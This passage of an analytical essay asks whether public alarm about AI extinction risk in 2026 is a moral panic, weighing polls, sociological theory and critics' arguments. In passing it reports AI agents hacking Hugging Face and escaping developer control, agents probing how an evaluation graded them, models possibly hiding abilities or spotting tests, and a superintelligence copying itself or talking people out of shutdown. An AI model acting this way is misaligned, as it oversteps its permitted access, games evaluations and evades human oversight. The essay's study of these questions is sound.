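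Concern, the first of Goode and Ben-Yehuda's criteria, clearly holds. The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for *Politico* from 13 to 15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) breaks the 63 per cent that Hammer quoted into three answers. Seventeen per cent called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 per cent called the risk significant and 26 per cent, the largest of the three groups, called it moderate. Another 22 per cent saw a very small risk or none, according to Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026). Forty-eight per cent wanted to pause development and 31 per cent wanted to continue.

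Many Americans already held this belief before Coxon resigned. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported that, in a survey of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two top issues. The two polls used different questions, so the difference between their figures does not measure a change in opinion. Still, Jain's figures and the Blue Rose result together suggest that the autumn changed how much people thought about the danger more than whether they believed in it.

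The evidence for consensus is mixed. In the *Politico* poll, 70 per cent of Kamala Harris voters and 60 per cent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk. The split is wider in YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, where the share of liberals concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) shows a similar gap over AI's risks in general, which 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called very serious.

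Americans agreed more about the remedy, which was fairly mild. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported that eight in ten wanted to keep AI under human control. Respondents in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) wanted to slow development without stopping it and were optimistic about what AI could do for science.

Volatility is impossible to judge by early December. Interest in extinction also surged in 2023, and Weiss-Blatt has already declared the panic over once. If attention collapses again, critics will be able to point to two short bursts of alarm. The campaign behind them is much older, which suits Becker's professional reformer better than Cohen's sudden uproar. (Disproportionality, the remaining criterion apart from hostility, needs a separate estimate of the danger.)

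### Who is the folk devil?

The machine makes a poor folk devil because the system that campaigners fear does not exist yet, and no magistrate can punish it as a warning to others. The public also has human culprits in mind. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent of respondents were concerned about a threat to human survival, but Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others.

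In November, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. They included Max Tegmark and Steven Pinker. Pinker rejects AI doom, so signing the statement does not prove that someone expects extinction. Anthropic fails Cohen's test of a suitable enemy because, like the police in the Stephen Lawrence case, it has the power to answer back.

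The industry's leaders are the third possible folk devil. Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in 2026, and OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". The wider public was less hostile. About half of *Politico*'s respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction mean it, and 26 per cent thought they were marketing their products. People do not usually think a folk devil is so sincere. The fit with the hostility criterion is therefore mixed, because there is plenty of hostility but it has no settled target.

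### What researchers have measured

Two groups of researchers have looked for panic or moral conviction in public attitudes to AI, though neither studied extinction warnings directly.

Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025), in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, tried to observe a panic from its beginning. They surveyed a Dutch panel about ChatGPT in four rounds between January and October 2023, as the usable sample fell from 1,212 people to 750. They collected 2,056 news articles and used software to classify each sentence about ChatGPT as negative, neutral or positive. They then estimated how much of this coverage each person had seen from the outlets they reported using.

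Neither the coverage nor public opinion became more negative, as both should have if a panic had been starting. The share of negative sentences fell. On a scale from 1 (ChatGPT will make society worse) to 7 (better), the average answer was 3.58 in the first round and 3.59 in the last. It dipped to 3.32 in March and April, around the time of the pause letter, but only people who had heard of ChatGPT answered this question, so people who had just learned of it may explain the dip. People who saw more coverage learned of ChatGPT sooner, but the tone of that coverage did not predict what they thought of it.

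This counts against the idea that newspapers easily frighten their readers about a new technology, at least in the Netherlands in 2023. It is only indirect evidence about fear of extinction, because someone can find a chatbot useful and still fear its successors. The last round also took place almost three years before Coxon resigned, and Dubèl and colleagues acknowledged that a panic might not have happened yet.

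In the working paper *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, Victória Oldemburgo de Mello and her colleagues asked people about four uses of AI, namely art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Most participants did not oppose AI, but most of those who did said they would keep their view even if AI proved beneficial, which the researchers took as a sign of moral intuition. A single factor best explained attitudes across the four uses, so a person who objected to AI art was also more likely to object to AI legal tools. The team also analysed 69,890 headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found AI at least as moralised as vaccines and genetically modified food.

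These results concern general hostility to AI. Fear of extinction is a fear about consequences, so a campaigner who would give up the cause if advanced AI were proved safe would fail this test of moral conviction. Michael Inzlicht, Oldemburgo de Mello's doctoral supervisor, called AI a "normal technology" despite "all the hype and doom" when he introduced Oldemburgo de Mello's *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (2026), but neither study had tested that claim.

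### An inverted panic?

In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) accept that there is a moral panic about AI but argue that it reverses the usual pattern. In Cohen's cases, respectable outsiders denounced a weak group. In the AI panic, they say, the main people spreading the alarm are the chief executives, chief scientists and investors of the AI companies, and the target is a fictional, humanlike version of their own software.

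They think the companies gain from this in several ways. A product looks more valuable if people believe it is powerful enough to end civilisation. Debate about a future machine draws attention away from the industry's use of electricity, water, labour and other people's work. Expensive licensing rules could shut out smaller competitors. A company can also blame its mistakes on a machine said to have a will of its own. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Luccioni and LaCroix object that talk of "rogue" agents presented a corporate security failure as a quirk of the technology.

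The point about blame is sound whether or not there is a panic. But the same incident counts against their view that loss of control is speculative, since the agents did something their developer had not intended. Their account of who started the alarm is weaker. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Tegmark did not run AI companies, and Luccioni and LaCroix themselves mention revered researchers and open letters with thousands of signatures. Becker also did not require moral entrepreneurs to be disinterested outsiders. His main example was a government bureau that stood to gain from the law it wanted. AI is unusual because some of the people warning of the danger are also creating it.

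A month earlier, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, had given three replies to this kind of argument. The first is that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance of human extinction, or of similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at 10 per cent or higher, and 72 per cent wanted safety research to have higher priority. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak about the danger. Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in equity when he left OpenAI and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it.

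The Philadelphia newspaper that covered the Frame Fellowship wrote that most experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. A researcher can agree with that and still think a catastrophe has a one in ten chance of happening eventually.

Alexander's second reply is that the leaders were worried before they had anything to sell. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, Amodei had a long conversation with Yudkowsky and others about how to deal with the dangers of superintelligence. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said publicly that he hoped AI developers could learn to cooperate, because he feared a race in which they neglected safety. Alexander's third reply is that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". The *Politico* poll gives this some support, since a company looking for customers would be unlikely to pay to persuade 48 per cent of the public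 to halt its work.

The survey is Alexander's best evidence, and it refutes the claim that companies invented the fear. It doesn't show whether they now profit from it. Amodei's record suggests that he is sincere, but he could still favour rules that suit his company.

Karpf accepts that the insiders are sincere but thinks this proves little. In his view they belong to the Rationalist community, an online movement devoted to clear thinking, whose members have talked one another into the same extreme conclusions. He calls them "ideologues" rather than impartial experts. This might explain agreement within a small circle in San Francisco, but it does little to explain the answers of 1,580 conference researchers, unless most of them belong to the circle too. Karpf also says that these people want the industry to regulate itself, which is hard to reconcile with the campaign for SB 1047. But he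 is right that sincerity is not evidence, since Becker's crusaders were also sincere and some of them were wrong.

### The campaign against the campaigners

Opponents of AI safety groups have organised too. Johnston gathered more than 10,000 posts from Twitter, using keyword searches and AI tools, and sorted them into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", attacking METR, and arguing, as Lind did, that existing liability law could do the job of new regulation. Each line of attack spiked just after Coxon resigned. Many of the busiest accounts had links to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or industry-backed political groups such as Leading the Future.

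Johnston is an advocate himself, having founded the Midas Project, which campaigns for closer scrutiny of AI companies. He chose the accounts because they were promoting the attacks, so his collection can't be used to estimate what share of criticism comes from people with industry ties. He also found active critics with no known ties, including some on the left who dismiss the warnings as hype. A sudden spike in criticism is weak evidence of coordination, because critics acting independently would also have responded to the biggest AI story of the month. Johnston does show that well-connected people were pushing the same message, and he concedes that safety groups are well funded too.

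Becker's term "moral entrepreneur" fits opponents of AI safety advocacy awkwardly, because much of their campaign aims to prevent new rules. Their treatment of the people they attack is closer to what Cohen described. "Doomer" is now used much as "mod" was in 1964. It groups academics, former employees and donors together and marks them all as troublemakers. Unlike the teenagers Cohen studied, though, the people called doomers have money and a large audience of their own.

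## Does calling the warnings a moral panic show that they are wrong?

No, because the way people campaign for a claim does not settle whether it is true. A critic may show that AI safety groups are zealous, rich and good at getting headlines, but whether advanced AI could kill everyone depends on how such systems behave and what people do about them.

### The genetic fallacy and its limits

People commit the genetic fallacy when they judge a claim true or false by where it came from instead of by the evidence for it. A smoke-alarm salesman may have a selfish reason to tell a family that their house is on fire, but the family should still look for smoke. Readers can learn a good deal about how the warnings spread from Weiss-Blatt's figures on donors, but anyone who uses those figures to show that the danger is imaginary commits the fallacy.

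The critics' best answer is that people rely on someone else's word for most of what they believe about AI. Readers can check an argument that is set out step by step, whatever the researcher's salary. But if a researcher says only "I have worked on these systems and I am frightened", readers have to rely on the researcher's judgement, so money and ambition matter. In their May 2023 paper *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, Grady and Castro argue that many alarmists exaggerate because alarm attracts funding. Social pressure can also distort honest testimony. Agreement among a hundred people is weaker evidence if they picked up the view from one another than if they reached it separately, which is the useful part of Karpf's complaint about the Rationalists.

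People who say there is little to fear deserve the same scrutiny. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) notes that executives have usually played down the risks of their products, as in the tobacco and energy industries.

A speaker can earn some trust by acting against their own interest. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, listed actions by Anthropic that seemed inconsistent with its warnings, such as dropping its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Amodei replied by listing measures that had cost the company money, including strict filters against help with biological weapons. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he conceded that someone could suggest an ulterior motive for each. The exchange helps readers decide how far to trust Amodei, but not whether a future model will escape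 control.

An example with invented numbers shows how much we can learn from the mere existence of a moral crusade. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the danger is real, and that a crusade would arise in 60 per cent of worlds with the danger and 90 per cent of worlds without it. Out of 1,000 worlds, 100 contain the danger, and 60 of those have a crusade. The other 900 are safe, and 810 of those have a crusade. The danger is therefore real in 60 of the 870 worlds with a crusade, so seeing a crusade lowers the chance from 10 per cent to about 7 per cent.

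Now swap the two rates. Crusades arise in 90 of the 100 dangerous worlds and 540 of the 900 safe ones, so 90 of the 630 worlds with a crusade contain the danger. Seeing one now raises the chance to about 14 per cent. If the two rates were equal, the chance would stay at 10 per cent. The general rule is:

odds after seeing a crusade = odds before × (rate of crusades with the danger ÷ rate without it)

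The label "moral crusade" is evidence against the warnings only to the extent that crusades are more likely when there is no danger than when there is one. Nobody knows how often crusades arise in either case. A real danger gives people an extra reason to campaign, so it is hard to see why a campaign's existence alone should count against the warnings.

Critics would have a stronger argument if they pointed to more specific traits. If campaigners who earn their living by raising alarm, or who never revise a forecast, usually turn out to be wrong, then finding those traits in AI safety groups should make us think their warnings are less likely to be right. Testing whether such campaigners are usually wrong would require comparing campaigns that proved right with campaigns that proved wrong, and studies of moral panics mostly cover those that proved wrong.

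### Out of proportion to what?

"Moral panic" is a stronger charge than "moral crusade" because it means that the concern is out of proportion to the threat. A critic has to show that the concern is excessive before using the label, and cannot use the label as proof.

The British sociologist P. A. J. Waddington raised this problem in a 1986 paper on the mugging scare that Stuart Hall and his colleagues had studied. Hall's group argued that the reaction was out of proportion to the crime. Waddington reexamined the crime figures, thought they did show a growing problem, and asked how much concern an increase of that size deserved. No one had a standard for how much press coverage or punishment a given number of robberies warranted. Without one, he argued, "moral panic" was a polemical term rather than an analytical one.

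Goode and Ben-Yehuda thought researchers could still recognise exaggeration by certain signs. Campaigners may inflate their figures or make them up. The public may worry far more about one harm than about another that does as much damage, or much more this year than last even though the problem has not grown. These tests work well for drug deaths, because a researcher can compare the claims with death certificates.

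They work less well for extinction, for which there are no death records. The best-known figures are people's stated probabilities, such as those in the survey of conference researchers that Alexander cited. Ben Landau-Taylor, who wrote Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, argues that pooling such guesses gives us no information about when superhuman AI will arrive, and cites research on forecasting in support. If the guesses about extinction are equally uninformative, the survey can't be used to show either that the alarm is justified or that it is excessive.

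The test of timing is easier to apply, and it does not favour the critics, because more than the public mood had changed when attention jumped in September 2026. Over the summer, AI agents had broken out of their developers' control in several incidents. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that in the Hugging Face hack, hundreds of OpenAI's agents were trying to find out how an evaluation was grading them. People can disagree about what this implies for human survival.

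Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent", and says she is being generous. She writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether more powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on tests of alignment (how far a model pursues the goals its developers intended), but training may simply have taught the models to do well on the tests. Critics can fairly cite this uncertainty against anyone who states a confident probability of doom, but it applies equally to critics who are confident that the alarm is too great.

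The Canadian sociologist Sheldon Ungar argued in 2001 that the moral panic model fits poorly where a danger is uncertain and could be catastrophic. He contrasted the delinquents and drug users of the classic studies with nuclear, chemical and environmental hazards. Scientists disagree about how large such hazards are, and officials often try to calm the public instead of stirring it up. Cohen could test the headlines about Clacton against the £500 of damage done there, but nobody can make that comparison for a hazard that may do no harm for decades and then do a great deal. Extinction risk from AI is of this kind. Ungar's argument shows that the usual way of identifying a panic is unavailable here, but it does not show that the risk is high.

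Cohen himself came to worry about the opposite mistake, denying real harm. In *States of Denial* (2001) he studied how governments and ordinary people avoid facing atrocities and suffering. Some say that nothing happened. Others admit that something happened but call it something else, or accept the facts but deny that any response is needed. By the time he half-seriously proposed "good" moral panics a year later, he plainly thought that some alarm is warranted and that denial can be the worse mistake.

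The AI debate offers possible examples of denial. Trump flatly denied the danger when he used the word "hoax". Calvin's list included a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that incidents of its model Claude hacking outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and were not evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later backed away from the letter. But people who dismiss a danger are in denial only if the danger is real, so a campaigner who accuses others of denial needs an estimate of the danger as much as a critic who accuses others of panic does.

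People often make the accusation without any such estimate. Audrey Watters, a critic of educational technology, describes in *Moral Panic, Moral Imagination* how pundits use "moral panic" to dismiss anyone who objects to phones, social media or AI in children's lives. She argues that the phrase makes objectors sound hysterical and unscientific, and implies that having a moral position is reactionary. She wonders what those pundits make of Pope Leo XIV, whose encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* warns that AI can de-skill workers and put them under automated surveillance.

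Watters writes about schools and work, so her examples concern general hostility to AI, not fear of extinction, but her point about dismissal applies to both. However, an accusation that people use to avoid an argument may still be true. Old newspapers show that objectors to new technology have sometimes been hysterical.

### The record of earlier alarms

Critics could try to get around the problem of measurement by arguing that if earlier fears of new technology came to nothing, this one probably will too. Kitson (2026), in *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, recalls that newspapers in the 1940s called the first electronic computers "the controlled monster" and warned that the monster might soon be in control.

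Grady and Castro turn this argument into a "tech panic cycle" with four stages:

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Trusting Beginnings | Few people know the technology and fear is low, until alarmists notice it |
| Rising Panic | Campaigners, threatened industries, politicians and journalists spread the fear until only the most outrageous claims stand out |
| Deflating Fears | The public uses the technology and sees that many of the fears will not come true |
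| Moving On | People ridicule the old fears, and the alarmists find a newer technology |

Grady and Castro's examples of past panics concern printed books, recorded sound and film. American newspapers in the late nineteenth century blamed novels for suicides and runaway boys, and in 1927 a physician at Heidelberg blamed jazz for tooth decay. Grady and Castro placed generative AI in the stage of rising panic and inferred that fear of it would fade as the earlier fears had. They advised lawmakers to put off any rules aimed at generative AI until that happened.

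Grady and Castro's cycle has no timetable, which makes their prediction very hard to test. Their history of the fear of books runs from a fifteenth-century abbot to a Vancouver newspaper in 1952. On that scale, the surge of concern in 2026 does not refute the prediction, and another in 2040 would not either. They may also have misjudged the stage of the cycle. Dubèl and colleagues found no clear sign of a panic over ChatGPT in the Netherlands during the months when, according to Grady and Castro, panic was rising.

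Some of the old complaints had substance too. American musicians began refusing to make records in 1942 and returned to recording after they won royalties, so their dispute was partly about who should be paid. The fears about jazz, unlike some fears about AI, were not about human extinction. People who use a chatbot every day can learn that many fears about chatbots were silly, but this teaches them much less about a later system that can act without them.

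If the cycle were a general law, the telephone should have set it off. Andrew Heisel, writing in the *New York Times* in March 2026, reviewed over 40,000 articles, including every headline in a newspaper database that mentioned the telephone during its first thirty years. He found no evidence of panic, although people had plenty to dislike about the telephone. There was some unease. *The Wire Devils*, an article in the journal *American Quarterly*, reproduces an 1888 cartoon in which bankers and doctors hang in the web of a spider representing the Bell company. The cartoonist may have been objecting to Bell's monopoly as much as to the telephone itself.

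Heisel studied only the telephone, so he cannot say how common panics are. But the telephone changed daily life enormously without causing one, which suggests that the newness of AI is not enough to explain why people fear it.

A list of past panics is also a biased sample, because writers choose fears that came to nothing. Warnings that proved right end up in histories of chemistry or public health. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed this. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed to cut production of the chemicals. Landau-Taylor's long catalogue of failed apocalypses mentions chlorofluorocarbons once, among the problems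 that industry has solved, but industry solved this one after governments had acted on the warning. When a warning leads people to prevent a disaster, it may easily look like a false alarm later.

Extinction warnings differ from other warnings because nobody would survive to record a correct one. Any historian will therefore find that every past prediction of human extinction failed, whatever the odds were at the time. This makes the record of failed predictions weaker evidence against current warnings than it seems.

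Landau-Taylor cites the record of past predictions, but he also grants that each prediction needs judging on its own reasoning and that technology's power to destroy grows over time. His main complaint is that prophets of doom jump from "possible in principle" to "happening soon". For example, he quotes a 2020 forecast in which Cotra admitted to assuming a "relatively unrealistic path" to transformative AI because it was simpler to analyse. This objection is better than comparing the warnings to those about jazz, because it identifies a particular assumption that a forecaster can defend or give up.

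### Arguing about the danger itself

Nobody can test extinction the way Ferguson wanted researchers to test chatbots, but people can still examine each claim in the case for or against the warnings separately. Swoboda and colleagues did this with three arguments that critics of extinction warnings often make in the press. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. That is a reason to read the paper carefully, and it sets out the premises of each argument so that readers can examine them.

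One of them is the "distraction argument", which Bender also makes. Swoboda and colleagues list four ways in which talk of extinction might distract people from present harm, such as by raising investment in AI or drawing legislators' attention to the future. For each, they ask whether the effect exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it distracts anyone. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Governor Newsom signed bills on deepfakes in the same month that he vetoed SB 1047. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument lacks evidence, though they accept that some trade-offs are likely. Even if the argument succeeded, it would show only that the warnings do some harm, and the danger could still be real.

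Another argument holds that AI becomes dangerous only through human failings such as recklessness or greed, so society should deal with those and need not spend much on scenarios of an AI takeover. Swoboda and colleagues answer that people may have to study the scenarios to learn which failings matter most. They add that if every possible disaster counts as a human failing, the premise is trivially true and gives no guidance.

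The "checkpoints" argument is the most interesting of the three because it addresses the danger directly. On this argument, a catastrophe would require people to build a superintelligence, give it resources and fail to switch it off, and they could stop at any of these points. Pinker's version is "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints are unreliable, since a system far cleverer than people could copy itself elsewhere or talk them out of shutting it down. This reply depends on abilities that many critics doubt AI will ever have.

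Stopping earlier requires developers to recognise the danger and cooperate, and Swoboda and colleagues noted that no leading AI company had joined the pause proposed in 2023. But Cotra reports that by September 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had said they had slowed part of their training to improve safety. That gives Pinker's side some support, although the companies slowed down only after their agents had misbehaved.

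Refuting three popular arguments does not show that the risk is high, and critics have better arguments. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on extinction risk and found many bold claims with little support. Some of the papers defined dangerous AI by its supposed consciousness or sentience. They conclude that nobody can prove or disprove such futures, only judge how plausible they are. This is a serious criticism of the academic literature up to September 2024, when they ran their search. It is less relevant to the incidents of 2026, because an agent can break into another company's servers without being conscious.

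Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, argues against doom on grounds that researchers can check as the technology changes. AI agents are capable but unreliable, and he thinks this gap between capability and reliability protects people from a sudden takeover for now. He does not expect the gap to last, and he worries more about how people will reorganise their work around AI to close it.

AI companies now publish arguments about risk in a form that outsiders can dispute. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports its conclusion about misalignment with eight numbered claims, the first of which is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities. The report also lists ways it could be wrong, for instance if models realise they are being tested more often than Anthropic believes. A summary on a security blog, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the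 company had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

METR examined that argument in its October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which the reviewers describe as fairly lightweight. They worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. They judged the risk to be low as of July 2026, more because of the models' limited abilities than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

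This gives critics of the warnings considerable support, since anyone who says that those models were about to kill everyone has to explain why METR disagreed. Campaigners can reply that few of them make that claim, and that a reassurance based on limited ability will no longer hold as the models improve. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had taken much the same position a year earlier. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he called most current models "pretty well aligned" but said he was still very worried about later ones.

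How long the reassurance holds depends partly on how much AI speeds up AI research. In November, METR again agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Readers therefore cannot check that evidence and have to decide how far to trust METR.
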